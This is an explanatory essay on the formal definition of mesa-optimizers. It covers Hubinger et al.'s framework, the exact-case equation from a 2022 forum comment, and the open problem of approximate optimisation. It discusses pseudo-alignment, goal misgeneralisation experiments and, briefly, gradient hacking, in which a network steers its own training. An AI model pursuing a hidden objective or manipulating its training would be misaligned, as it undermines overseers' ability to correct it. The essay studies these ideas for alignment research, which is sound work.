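# Mesa-optimizers that optimise only approximately: the problem of describing them mathematically

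## What a mesa-optimizer is and what counts as approximate

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine learning model that runs a search. Given an input, it goes through candidate plans, moves or answers, scores them by an internal criterion, and acts on one that scores well. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) because they worried that the internal criterion might differ from the one the developers trained for. If a mesa-optimizer always found its best candidate, a short equation would describe it. Real systems examine only some candidates, estimate their scores and sometimes choose badly, and there is no agreed mathematical description of such systems. A commenter on the 2022 post *An Observation about Hubinger et al.'s Framework for Learned Optimization* sketched a formalisation of the exact case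 and left the approximate case for future work.

### Training as a search over models

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers choose an objective, such as a measure of error, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the weights to improve the network's score on it. The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in whatever direction improves the score, often many thousands of times. Since every setting of the weights is a different model, training is a search through a space of models. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment and the objective is the reward it collects there. This training produces a policy, a rule that maps each state of the environment to an action.

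Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, policies, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function, and if it represents that function explicitly. Gradient descent and route planners both fit this definition. If gradient descent produces a network that plans routes internally, the training process is the base optimizer and the network is the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", one level down instead of up). "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and the algorithm it runs, not to a small agent inside it.

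On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. It is the product of optimisation by a human designer, who searched through possible tools for holding water and chose the cap.

Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) had used the cap, an example he credits largely to Abram Demski, to argue against a rival kind of definition, on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. Filan conceded that a defender could exclude the cap by requiring that calling a thing an optimizer be the simplest way to describe it, since a cap is more simply described as a rigid object of a certain shape. His second example was his liver,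 which is complicated. Without it his bank balance would be much lower, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank balance. He was also uneasy about the added condition, because a system that falls short of the optimum in complicated but predictable ways should surely still count as an optimizer. Reviewing the post later, he wrote that to the best of his knowledge nobody had developed a definition that refers to a system's mechanism and avoids his counterexamples.

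Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as an example of a network that clearly does search. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) describes this game-playing network, which has a tree search built into its structure. An encoder turns the screen image into a vector. For each available action, one learned function predicts the vector of the next state and another predicts the immediate reward. Repeating this gives a tree of all action sequences up to a fixed depth, which was at most three in the experiments. A learned value function then estimates how much reward would follow from each predicted state, and a backup step passes these estimates back to the root, giving each action currently available to the agent one score. TreeQN's search was designed by people, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network with enough capacity could come to implement something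 similar through training alone.

TreeQN is already an approximate optimiser. Its tree covers only a few steps, and it relies on learned estimates for everything beyond them. It also doesn't strictly maximise when it passes values back up the tree. Textbook planning gives a state the value of its best follow-up action, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used a weighted average that favours better actions (a softmax), because this lets training adjust every branch of the tree, not just the best one.

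The difference can change which action a planner picks. Suppose action A leads to a state whose two follow-ups are worth 2 and 0, action B leads to a state whose follow-ups are both worth 1.9, and nothing else matters. A planner that uses the maximum gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1.9, so it picks A. The softmax average is about 1.76 for A and 1.9 for B, so TreeQN would rank B higher, even though by its own estimates the best plan starts with A. The 2019 definition does not settle whether this is a mistake or whether the average was the criterion all along.

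Hubinger and colleagues offered speculative arguments about when training would tend to produce a mesa-optimizer without anyone intending it. For many models of the time, they thought it generally more favourable for training to do most of the optimising and leave behind a network of finely tuned rules of thumb. But they expected search to help where tasks vary a lot, because a model that searches can work out the right action for each case as it arises, while training would otherwise have to prepare rules for every case in advance. Search is also compact, since a general procedure for finding paths through any maze takes less space to describe than a turn-by-turn route through one enormous maze.

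### Three objectives

The base objective is the criterion that developers choose and the base optimizer uses to score whole models. The mesa-objective is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses internally to choose between candidates. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training, rather than one that somebody wrote down. If such a criterion ranks outcomes, decision theorists would call it a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

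The behavioural objective is the one a system appears to pursue, judged from its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, where inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Every object has a behavioural objective in a trivial and uninformative sense. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else.

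A system can also have an informative behavioural objective but little or no mesa-objective. On Filan's interview podcast, AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The agents clearly behaved as if they were trying to win. He guessed that they contained many heuristics and little search, so that "winning" described the training criterion and the behaviour but no criterion inside the agents.

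The base objective and the mesa-objective can come apart without anyone noticing during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. The base objective pays 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The criterion "reach something red" earns exactly the same reward in every training maze, so nothing in the reward separates the two. Now put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If its criterion is about doors it will go to a blue door. If its criterion is about redness it will navigate just as skilfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the first outcome robust alignment and the second pseudo-alignment. (The agent may of course also get lost, which is a failure of skill and reveals nothing about its objective.)

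Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment very close to this. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Their results show that "reach yellow things", the natural description of the goal, was partly wrong, and that the better description varied from one agent to the next. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, and an agent can learn to spot the line through either channel. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem and others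 did not, although the agents differed only in their training seed. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a red and a green line accounted for a little over half of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line.

Such preferences can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, most of them unlike anything in its training. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, fitted the scores on some of the pairs, and correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did in these mazes, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw.

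This evidence concerns behavioural objectives and doesn't establish that the agents search or contain a mesa-objective in the 2019 sense. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a piece of cheese always near the top right corner of the maze. In some new mazes the network goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, while in others it goes to the cheese. Its goals depend on context, and it represents them redundantly in many places, so describing it as one explicit objective plus a search is awkward at best.

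Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with systems that push coherently towards an unsafe objective, and they assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Search may be unnecessary because a large set of heuristics might steer a system just as consistently, and it may be insufficient because a model could search using a criterion that changes from one input to the next.

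Hubinger defends the definition on AXRP by arguing that we cannot tell from behaviour in training whether a model searches or reaches the same answers by heuristics, though the two kinds of model may act very differently in new situations. This is a good reason to care about mechanism, but it does not show that search is the right mechanism to look for.

### Two meanings of "approximate"

Hubinger and colleagues use "approximate alignment" for a mesa-objective that roughly matches the base objective, with some error because the network cannot represent the objective perfectly in its weights. Approximate optimisation instead means that the system only roughly maximises its mesa-objective, whatever that objective is.

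Approximate alignment and approximate optimisation are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the base objective rewards short routes out of a maze. One network compares every route but measures length so coarsely that 41 steps and 44 steps get the same score. Another measures length exactly but examines only twenty of several thousand routes. Both will sometimes take 44 steps where 41 would do. The first network is approximately aligned and optimises perfectly, so more search time would change nothing. The second already has the right objective, and more search time would help it find shorter routes. A network can have both defects, and errors in the search can even make a wrong objective look right in training, which Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment.

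The open mathematical problem is how to describe approximate optimisation. In their formula relating the base objective to the mesa-objective, Hubinger and colleagues assumed that the mesa-optimizer computes an optimal policy for its objective. The formula relies on argmax, which returns the candidate with the highest score.

In the AXRP interview, Filan questioned that assumption with a contrived program. Its variable "my_utility" favours long paths through a maze, but a programmer has mistakenly set "my_maximizer" to argmin, which returns the lowest-scoring candidate. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Going by the variable names, its objective is to find long paths, and it is very bad at it. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the negative of the labelled one, which seems right.

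But Filan's point also applied to ordinary optimizers, including the ones he writes himself. They often miss the maximum, and then it seems we must either trust the label or declare that whatever came out was the objective. He asked whether there was a third option. Hubinger replied by reserving the word "mesa-optimizer" for models that contain a relatively coherent search process and objective, and accepting that many models have neither. This narrows the concept sensibly, but it doesn't specify how far from the maximum a search may land, or how often, before the objective no longer counts as the search's own.

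Developers already make claims that depend on the answer. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" of a kind that would raise the risks under discussion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely in the models it covers, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because of how the company trained and assessed the current ones. Such judgements can be reasonable without a formal theory, but saying that a model lacks a certain goal still presupposes some account of what having that goal would consist in. If only exact maximisers have goals, then practically every real network lacks them, including one that pursues something harmful with moderate success. If any behaviour that fits some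 objective is enough, then everything has goals, including the bottle cap.

Proofs depend even more on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues note that formal verification, which uses algorithms to prove that a system has a given property, cannot yet rule out dangerous optimisation inside a network, because there is no formal specification of optimisation to check against. They also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. If only exact maximisation counts as optimisation, the conjecture could be true even if the smallest circuit for some problem ran a search that skips most candidates and usually finds a good one.

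## The exact case written as an equation

The equation for an exact mesa-optimizer comes from a comment on *An Observation about Hubinger et al.'s Framework for Learned Optimization*, a May 2022 post objecting to the 2019 framework. Spencer Becker-Kahn, who posts on the AI Alignment Forum as carboniferous_umbraculum, argued there that the base objective and the mesa-objective apply to different kinds of thing, so it makes no sense to ask whether they agree. The commenter gave the equation while writing out what comparing them would require.

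### Two objectives with different domains

In Becker-Kahn's setup, the base optimizer searches through a space S of systems, and the base objective f gives each system in S a number. The systems all perform some task, and X is the set of instances of that task. If the task is to play Go, each x in X is a board position and s(x) is the move that system s makes there. Suppose one of the systems, m, is a mesa-optimizer. Whenever m has to produce an output, it searches a second space, Σ, for elements that score highly on the mesa-objective, g. The domain of g, meaning the set of inputs it accepts, is Σ.

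So f scores Go programs, while g scores moves or plans inside one Go program. Yet Hubinger and colleagues describe inner alignment as the problem of eliminating the gap between the two objectives. They call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on new kinds of input as well as on training inputs.

Becker-Kahn asks what it could mean for f and g to "agree". Suppose f scores a program 0.62 because it wins 62% of its games, and inside the program g scores a move 7. These numbers neither agree nor disagree, because one is for a program and the other is for a move. He therefore also finds the word "gap" misleading, since it suggests two comparable things separated by a distance that a clever idea might close. The only literal agreement he could think of was a very odd case in which f and g are the same function, or S and Σ are the same space. Such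 a network would have to choose its moves by searching through whole networks.

Becker-Kahn looked for a definition in Hubinger's later writing and didn't find one. Under Hubinger's revised terminology, a mesa-optimizer is inner aligned when the policy that would best serve its mesa-objective is "impact aligned" with the base objective. But Hubinger defines impact alignment only between an agent and humans, as the agent not taking actions that people would judge bad or dangerous, so the definition doesn't explain what it means to be impact aligned with a function. Becker-Kahn has a similar complaint about internalization, the process by which training is supposed to adjust the mesa-objective towards the base objective until the model is robustly aligned. Hubinger and colleagues explain it by saying that information about the base objective flows into the model through training, which Becker-Kahn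 thought was close to restating the claim. Moving one function towards another requires some notion of distance between them, and functions on different domains don't automatically have one.

From this Becker-Kahn concludes that robust alignment, in the 2019 sense, is impossible. Whenever a trained model optimises, he writes, people have to accept that it is pursuing an objective nobody explicitly designed. But his argument shows only that "robustly aligned" has no definite meaning at the level of generality Hubinger and colleagues were aiming for, and robust alignment can't be shown to be impossible until someone defines it. He concedes much of this near the end of the post, where he writes that a close reading shows only that one cannot keep both his formalisation and the exact 2019 framework. One way out is to drop robust alignment and treat weaker relations as the best case, such as proxy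 alignment, in which the model pursues a stand-in for the base objective. He also allows that one might restrict attention to a particular class of base objectives and define the comparison for that class.

One reply offered a counterexample to the impossibility claim. In a problem with three states, a system keeps a table of how much future reward it expects from each action in each state, and a standard learning rule corrects the table until it settles. The commenter asked how this system had not learnt its base objective. If the table has settled on the right values, choosing the action with the highest value in each state is the best possible behaviour. The table scores single actions and the base objective scores whole ways of behaving, but this mismatch does no harm because it is clear how the two kinds of score are related.

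The 2019 paper often relies on such a relation without spelling it out. In the example of the maze with red doors, "1 for reaching a door" and "1 for reaching something red" both score what the agent reaches, and they are easy to compare. The paper's formula for how the objectives are related also gives them a common domain. With B for the base objective, M for the mesa-objective and θ for the network's weights, it runs:

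θ∗ = argmax over θ of E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) = argmax over π of E[M(π | θ)]

E stands for the expected value. The second half of the formula describes the network: given its weights, it computes the policy π that scores highest on its mesa-objective. The first half describes training, which selects the weights whose policy scores highest on the base objective. Training responds to the policy and never to M directly, which is how a wrong M can survive. (Both halves are idealised. Gradient descent has no guarantee of finding the best weights, just as a network has none of finding the best policy.)

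Here B and M both score policies, so Becker-Kahn's objection does not apply. But a network that picks one Go move at a time need not internally compare complete ways of playing Go. If its internal criterion is about moves or plans, we must explain how to convert it into a criterion for policies before we can apply the formula. The glossary at the end of the paper avoids comparing functions by defining a mesa-optimizer as robustly aligned if it robustly optimizes for the base objective across distributions. But this definition no longer mentions the mesa-objective, which was supposed to agree with the base objective.

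### The four parts of the equation

The commenter's reconstruction fills in the missing step. Let O be the set of possible outputs. A model takes an instance of the task and returns an output, so it is a function from X to O, and S is the set of all such functions, which mathematicians write as O^X. The base objective f gives each of these functions a number. For each input x, the mesa-objective gₓ gives each candidate σ in Σ a number. Finally, an output map φ takes candidates to outputs. A mesa-optimizer is then a model that satisfies

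m(x) = φ(argmax gₓ)

with the argmax taken over all the candidates in Σ.

One example is a network that walks through mazes. The input x is a picture of a maze with the network's position marked. Σ contains every sequence of steps up to some length. The score gₓ(σ) is minus the number of steps if the sequence σ leads to the exit of this maze, and a very low number if it doesn't. The network finds the sequence with the highest score, which is the shortest route, and φ returns its first step, which the network then takes.

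Becker-Kahn had written g without the subscript. Another commenter explained that the choice of candidate must depend on the input x, because otherwise the search would return the same candidate every time and a constant could replace it. That commenter also wrote a looser version of the equation, in which the set of candidates may change with the input, as the legal moves in Go do, and the last step may use x and some randomness as well as the chosen candidate. The maze network can use a fixed Σ because gₓ can give very low scores to sequences that run into a wall.

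The argument for the existence of φ is that the model produces outputs, so something must connect the objects it searches through to those outputs. This is convincing, but it shows only that a connection exists, not that it is simple. In general, many candidates will lead to the same output, just as thousands of routes through a maze may begin with a step to the left.

### Turning both objectives into scores for outputs

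The equation alone doesn't make f and gₓ comparable. For that, the commenter converts each into a score for outputs.

The conversion of f is an assumption. Suppose that the inputs come from some probability distribution ν, and that there is a function u∗ which, for each input, gives every output a utility. Then require that

f(m) = E[u∗(x)(m(x))]

with the average taken over inputs x drawn from ν. In words, the score of a model is the average score of its outputs. For a network that labels photographs, u∗(x) could give 1 to the correct label for photograph x and 0 to every other label, and f would be the network's accuracy. The commenter had two reasons for expecting a suitable u∗ to exist. Gradient descent in practice does evaluate models by their outputs on tasks drawn from a distribution. And even for an arbitrary f, some regularity conditions should probably guarantee it, much as the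 axioms of expected utility theory guarantee that a person with sufficiently orderly preferences between gambles can be described by a utility function.

Those conditions rule out some objectives that a developer might well want. Suppose the only two inputs are paraphrases of one question, and a model can answer yes or no to each. Let f be 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If f were an average of separate scores for the two answers, the score of yes-yes plus the score of no-no would have to equal the score of yes-no plus the score of no-yes, because both sums contain each answer to each paraphrase once. The first sum is 2 and the second is 0, so no u∗ exists for this f unless one treats the pair of paraphrases as a single input.

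Penalties on the weights cause a different problem. Developers often add a term to the objective that favours small weights, so two networks with identical behaviour can get different scores even though they are the same element of O^X. Hubinger and colleagues describe this kind of selection on a model's internals as usually very coarse, so leaving it out may do little damage. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect which states it meets later, so ν cannot simply be a fixed distribution over states. For the maze, one can restore the averaging form by letting x be the whole maze and o the whole route walked. But u∗ then scores routes while the network outputs single steps, which brings back a small version of the type mismatch.

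The equation also lets f constrain u∗ only on inputs that ν covers, whereas robust alignment concerns other inputs too. In the maze with blue doors, the programmers' rule specifies u∗ on those other inputs, since it still gives a reward of 1 for a door. A network trained on labelled photographs has no such rule for a kind of photograph that nobody has labelled.

The conversion of gₓ needs only the output map. For each output o, look at all the candidates that φ sends to o and take the best of their scores:

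uₘ(x)(o) = the maximum of gₓ(σ) over all σ with φ(σ) = o

If no candidate leads to o, the model can never produce it, and uₘ(x)(o) is minus infinity (or, in the commenter's alternative, some very small number). The function uₘ is the mesa-objective redefined to score outputs instead of candidates. Like u∗, it takes an input and an output and returns a score.

Suppose that on one input the model has three candidates, a, b and c, with scores of 3, 1 and 2. The output map φ sends a and b to "left" and c to "right". The best candidate is a, so the model outputs left. The transported objective uₘ gives left 3, the larger of its two candidates' scores, and gives right 2. If there were a third output, "straight on", to which φ sent no candidate, it would get minus infinity. Suppose also that the base objective u∗ gives 1 to right and 0 to left on this input. Right then scores higher under u∗ and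 left scores higher under uₘ, so the claim that the two objectives disagree here has a definite meaning.

Because uₘ uses the maximum, an exact mesa-optimizer always produces an output that maximises uₘ. Its output comes from the candidate with the highest score of all, so uₘ gives that output the highest score and gives no other output a higher one. If the commenter had instead taken the average score of the candidates behind each output, left would get 2, the average of 3 and 1, and right would also get 2. The two outputs would then score equally under the transported objective, although the model always outputs left. Changing the score of b to 2.9 or minus 100 would change neither the output nor uₘ, because b is only the second-best way of going left and an exact search uses only the best.

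The mesa-objective can also be defined on whole models, as f is, by averaging uₘ(x)(s(x)) over the inputs for each model s in S. The model m gets the highest possible average, since on every input x its output maximises uₘ(x). EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* starts from objectives of this kind. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical process in which a network influences its own training so that gradient descent ends up promoting the network's objective along with the developers'. In that work, the base objective and the mesa-objective are comparable by definition, because both are functions from a network's parameters to the real numbers, possibly with the condition that each gives the same value to networks that behave the same on all inputs. The averaged version of uₘ satisfies this condition because it depends on a model only through its outputs.

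Given u∗ and uₘ, robust alignment can have an ordinary definition. For example, one could require that on every input in some broad class, the outputs that score highest under uₘ also score highest under u∗. An exact mesa-optimizer that meets this requirement is conceivable, so the claim that robust alignment is impossible fails. The complaint about undefined terms still holds, because whether a model counts as robustly aligned depends on Σ, φ, u∗ and the class of inputs, and the 2019 definition specifies none of them.

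### Other replies to the post

One commenter disputed that different domains are a problem, and imagined two robots, one trying to turn everything into paperclips and the other into staples. The robots are obviously trying to steer the same world in different directions, which we could express by giving each a utility function over states of the world. But each robot uses its preferences to search over its own actions, so by Becker-Kahn's reasoning we couldn't call their preferences misaligned with each other. The commenter added that these utility functions are part of our abstract model of the robots and aren't physically inside them, but that we can still use them where the model is valid.

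The example shows that objectives with different domains can still be compared, but it assumes that both robots have goals about the world. Whether a trained network has such goals is part of what needs finding out. Another commenter, who thought Becker-Kahn's point really important, wrote that developers typically design the base objective to evaluate things in the world as humans understand it, while the mesa-objective evaluates things in the model's own picture of the world or, if the model has no such picture, something more local such as the actions themselves. A network that simply favours stepping left has a mesa-objective in the sense of the equation, but it may not be optimising for any state of the world.

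The commenter who wrote the looser version of the equation suggested a test that compares the objectives without transporting either of them. The test keeps the model's search the same but replaces its objective g with another objective g′. If the model would score better on the base objective f with g′ than with g, then g is not fully aligned with f. In the three-candidate example, suppose f gives 1 for right and 0 for left. The model gets 0 on this input. Raising the score of c from 2 to 4 makes the model output right and get 1, so the original scores fail the test.

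The test fits how people think about game-playing programs, where a programmer can often rewrite the function that evaluates positions without changing the search. For a trained network, it relies on two assumptions that the commenter called questionable. The first is that the network has a definite search procedure that is separable from the objective. A network that has only ever looked for exits might generate only routes that head towards an exit, and it would keep considering the same routes if given a new objective. The second is that the part of f that depends on the model's outputs is separable from any other part, such as a penalty on weights. The commenter didn't expect much trouble from the second assumption, since whoever designs the training presumably understands how it evaluates models.

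The commenter also noticed that the test judges the search and the objective together, although the question was about the objective. If the search never reached c, the model would output left under every possible objective, so every objective would pass the test. The proposed remedy is to ignore how the model searches and compare typical candidates that score well under g with typical candidates that score well under g′. This helps, but it requires a threshold for scoring well. In the example, if the threshold is 3, every qualifying candidate leads to left, but if it is 2, a and c both qualify and lead in opposite directions. The exact equation needs no threshold because it uses only the top candidate.

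### What must be true for the equation to hold

The equation covers a special case. Its author acknowledges in the comment that a model might not always choose the argmax in practice. One could probably account for this somehow, the author writes, but the treatment of mesa-optimizers that optimise only approximately "still needs to be worked out more". The exact version applies only when four conditions hold.

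The maximum must be taken over a fixed set of candidates, Σ. When a search prunes most of its options, it is unclear whether Σ should contain everything the model could have considered or only what it did consider. In the example, a search that misses *a* will pick *c* and output "right", and whether that is a mistake depends on whether *a* belongs to Σ.

The model must also pick the best candidate every time. An exact optimizer needs a rule for ties, which the equation leaves out, but one is easily added. A model that sometimes picks c over a is a bigger problem, because the proof that its output maximises uₘ relies on it picking the top candidate.

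The third condition is that gₓ be a separate part of what the network computes. Without this condition, every model satisfies the equation. Σ can be the set of outputs, φ can leave each output unchanged, and gₓ can assign 1 to the model's actual output and 0 to every other output. This gₓ is the same kind of trivial objective as the bottle cap's. It fits because S contains only functions from inputs to outputs, which don't specify how the outputs are computed. The equation describes a mesa-optimizer only if Σ, gₓ and φ correspond to something inside the network, and checking this requires examining the network.

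Lastly, φ has to be the same for every input. The commenter acknowledged that it might not be, and expected that changing the definitions could fix this. Some variation is harmless, as when a robot with a damaged wheel needs different motor commands to carry out the same plan. But if φ can vary without restriction, the mesa-objective again loses its content, because an objective that scores candidate a highest on every input fits any model when φ maps a to whatever that model outputs.

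## The search space when most candidates are never examined

The exact equation takes a maximum over a fixed set of candidates, Σ, but few practical searches examine every candidate. A chess program looks at a tiny fraction of the ways a game could continue. Someone choosing a restaurant thinks of four or five places in a town with eighty. To write the equation for such a system, we must decide whether Σ contains only the candidates the system examined, also those it might have examined, or everything its objective could score. This choice can reverse the preferences we attribute to the system.

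### One model with two opposite objectives

In the earlier three-candidate example, which is invented, candidates a, b and c score 3, 1 and 2, and the output map sends a and b to "left" and c to "right". This time the model scores only b and c, so it picks c and outputs "right".

If Σ contains all three candidates, the transported objective uₘ assigns 3 to left and 2 to right, so the model goes right because of a fault in its search. If Σ contains only b and c, uₘ assigns 1 to left and 2 to right, so right is the better option and the search is exact. Both descriptions fit the same computation and output, but the objectives they attribute to the model rank left and right in opposite orders.

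The score of 3 for candidate a is hypothetical, since the model never computes it. It is what the model's scoring would return if given a. This assumes that the scoring can run separately from the part that proposes candidates.

Suppose the developers give the model more time, and it starts to examine a and goes left. On the first description, the model has become better at pursuing the objective it always had, while on the second, Σ has grown and the model has acquired a new preference. If the base objective rewards going right, the original model is aligned on this input under the second description. Under the first, it is a case of suboptimality alignment, because it behaves well only by overlooking the candidate its objective ranks highest.

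Defining Σ as the set of candidates the model examined is simple but too permissive. A model that examines only one candidate would exactly maximise every objective, because it has nothing else to compare that candidate with. It is too strict to include everything the objective can score, since some of those candidates may be impossible for the model to represent. For example, the score for maze routes may be well defined for a route of ten million steps that no version of the network could represent.

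A compromise is to count every candidate the model would reach with more time as part of the search space. This makes sense for a program that looks four moves ahead, since someone can set it to look five ahead. It also makes some sense for a language model that reasons in writing before it answers, since it can write for longer. But a network that passes each input once through a fixed number of layers has no such setting. Giving it more time means training a new network, which may have a different objective.

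Some algorithms skip most candidates and still find the best one, and for these Σ should clearly contain all the candidates, examined or not. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique in chess programs, abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already found. It skips most of the game tree and still returns a move as good as the full search would. Dynamic programming can skip even more. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and twenty items give over a million possible sets. If the weights are whole kilograms and the limit is 50, an algorithm can fill in a table of 1,000 entries, using earlier entries to calculate later ones. Each entry holds the best value for some of the items under some limit up to 50. The algorithm is certain to find the best set, though it compares hardly any complete sets.

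Learned pruning comes with no such proof, and the pruning rule can itself contain the goal. For example, a maze network might generate only routes that end at something red, then pick the shortest. It would still go to a red object in a maze with blue doors, even though its scoring function measures only length. The equation describes this network correctly if the search space Σ contains only routes to red things, but the restriction to red things, which matters most for safety, is then in Σ. Someone who read only the scoring function would conclude that the network's goal is to take short routes.

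### Systems that count as searches too easily

Without further conditions, every system counts as an exact search, because every system has a trivial objective like the bottle cap's. Requiring the candidates and scores to exist inside the system is not enough, because some systems meet that requirement and still don't look like optimizers.

An image classifier might score each of a thousand labels and report the one with the highest score. The labels are Σ, the scores are gₓ, and the output map leaves the selected label unchanged. Everything in the equation is physically present in the classifier, and the selection is exact. Yet the 2022 post *Searching for Search*, from the AI company Conjecture, cites image classifiers as an example of systems that narrow many possibilities down to a few without doing the kind of optimisation that worries people.

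Agents that take the maximum over learned action values are harder to classify. A deep Q-network estimates how much reward will follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent could be called an optimizer because it computes an argmax, and because training fits the estimates to reward, which brings them close to an explicit objective. But it may be choosing between four joystick directions, and all the foresight is already in the estimates. Another common training method produces networks that output action probabilities directly, without estimating reward, and such a network could behave identically. If the first has a mesa-objective and the second doesn't, then having one depends on something other than behaviour, as Hubinger and colleagues intended, but it is hard to say why this particular difference should matter.

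*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a 2023 post, discusses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the network design behind most language models) weighs the parts of its input by relevance. One could argue that an attention layer searches, because it scans many inputs and reweights them, and one could say the same of sparse linear regression, a statistical method for fitting data with few variables. The post calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers, while admitting that it might technically meet the 2019 definition. It then sets aside whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization and asks whether they can make long-term plans that would end in catastrophe. That is a sensible priority for safety work, but a mathematical description still needs an answer to the first question.

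*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best. It treats search as a matter of degree, so a process that evaluates more candidates is more search-like. Its central examples are gradient descent and A*, a route-finding algorithm, and its central non-example is a thermostat. On this measure, a network that ran five steps of gradient descent on a billion numbers would hardly be searching, because its result would depend mostly on whatever supplied the starting point and the error signal.

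John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that enumerating candidates is only brute-force search. He defined a general search process as one that takes a specification of an objective, from a broad class of objectives, and returns a plan that scores well on it. Human problem-solvers examine few complete solutions and spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. The post's author replied that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without trying any possibilities, and that it seems quite strange to call this a search algorithm.

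Wentworth's criterion blocks the triviality argument, because nobody can give a bottle cap or an ordinary classifier a new objective. But it also excludes a network that searches thoroughly for one objective fixed in its weights, which is the kind of system the term "mesa-optimizer" was coined for. We could relax the criterion to let an engineer change the objective by editing the weights, but people don't agree on how much of a network an engineer can edit before it becomes a different network. Counting candidates avoids this problem but has another, which becomes clear with skilled players.

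### Heuristics that stand in for search

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* uses the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. A second is too short for a sophisticated tree search, so the grandmaster relies on heuristics shaped by years of play, including many slow, explicit searches. The chosen move approximates the result of an optimisation, but the grandmaster is not performing a clean optimisation when choosing it. The post predicts that trained networks will similarly contain a messy stack of heuristics with search-like elements, and little that resembles Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that repeatedly simulates continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones.

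As players improve, they prune better and skip more steps. In some positions they know the best play for the next five rounds and needn't work through it. So they examine fewer candidates while choosing moves closer to those a full search would find. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* takes this to its limit in the comments, arguing that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action. If search means examining many candidates, such a system would not be searching. The number of candidates a system examines therefore reflects how it gets its answers, but is a poor measure of how well it optimises.

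The case for expecting heuristics rests on the transformer's architecture. In one pass, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and no layer can call itself, so to apply one step of an algorithm ten times, the network must learn that step separately in ten layers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* adds that an n-layer network that could manage only n steps of tree search would probably do worse than one that used the same layers for heuristics. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training favours the best approximate solution within a fixed amount of computation, and that search uses computation that could have gone into a better policy. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where search may be worth the computation.

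These arguments apply to a single pass and are weaker for a model that can write down intermediate results and reread them. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* accordingly places models with memory and written reasoning further along its spectrum of dangerous planners.

The post also made predictions that could be tested by examining networks. One was that a network trained on small knapsack problems would use heuristics with some aspects of the optimisation procedure, rather than rediscover the recursive or dynamic-programming solution. The post predicted the same for networks trained on mazes or chess. It also predicted that GPT-3 would use different internal circuits to suggest chess moves and Go moves, although one algorithm could in principle handle both.

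One reader of the post expected a network with more layers than the maximum weight in the knapsack problem to learn dynamic programming, and a shallower one perhaps to learn an approximate version. The reply was that such a finding would change the post's account of mesa-optimization quite a bit. Another reader objected that a network can represent many things at once in the same layer, so it might well be able to keep copies of a general search routine in several layers if the routine helped with many tasks. Readers also pointed to experiments in which transformers appear to run something like gradient descent within one pass. The post's predictions look too sweeping now that researchers have found planning in some trained networks, but its point about limited depth still holds for a single pass.

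### Candidates that are not solutions

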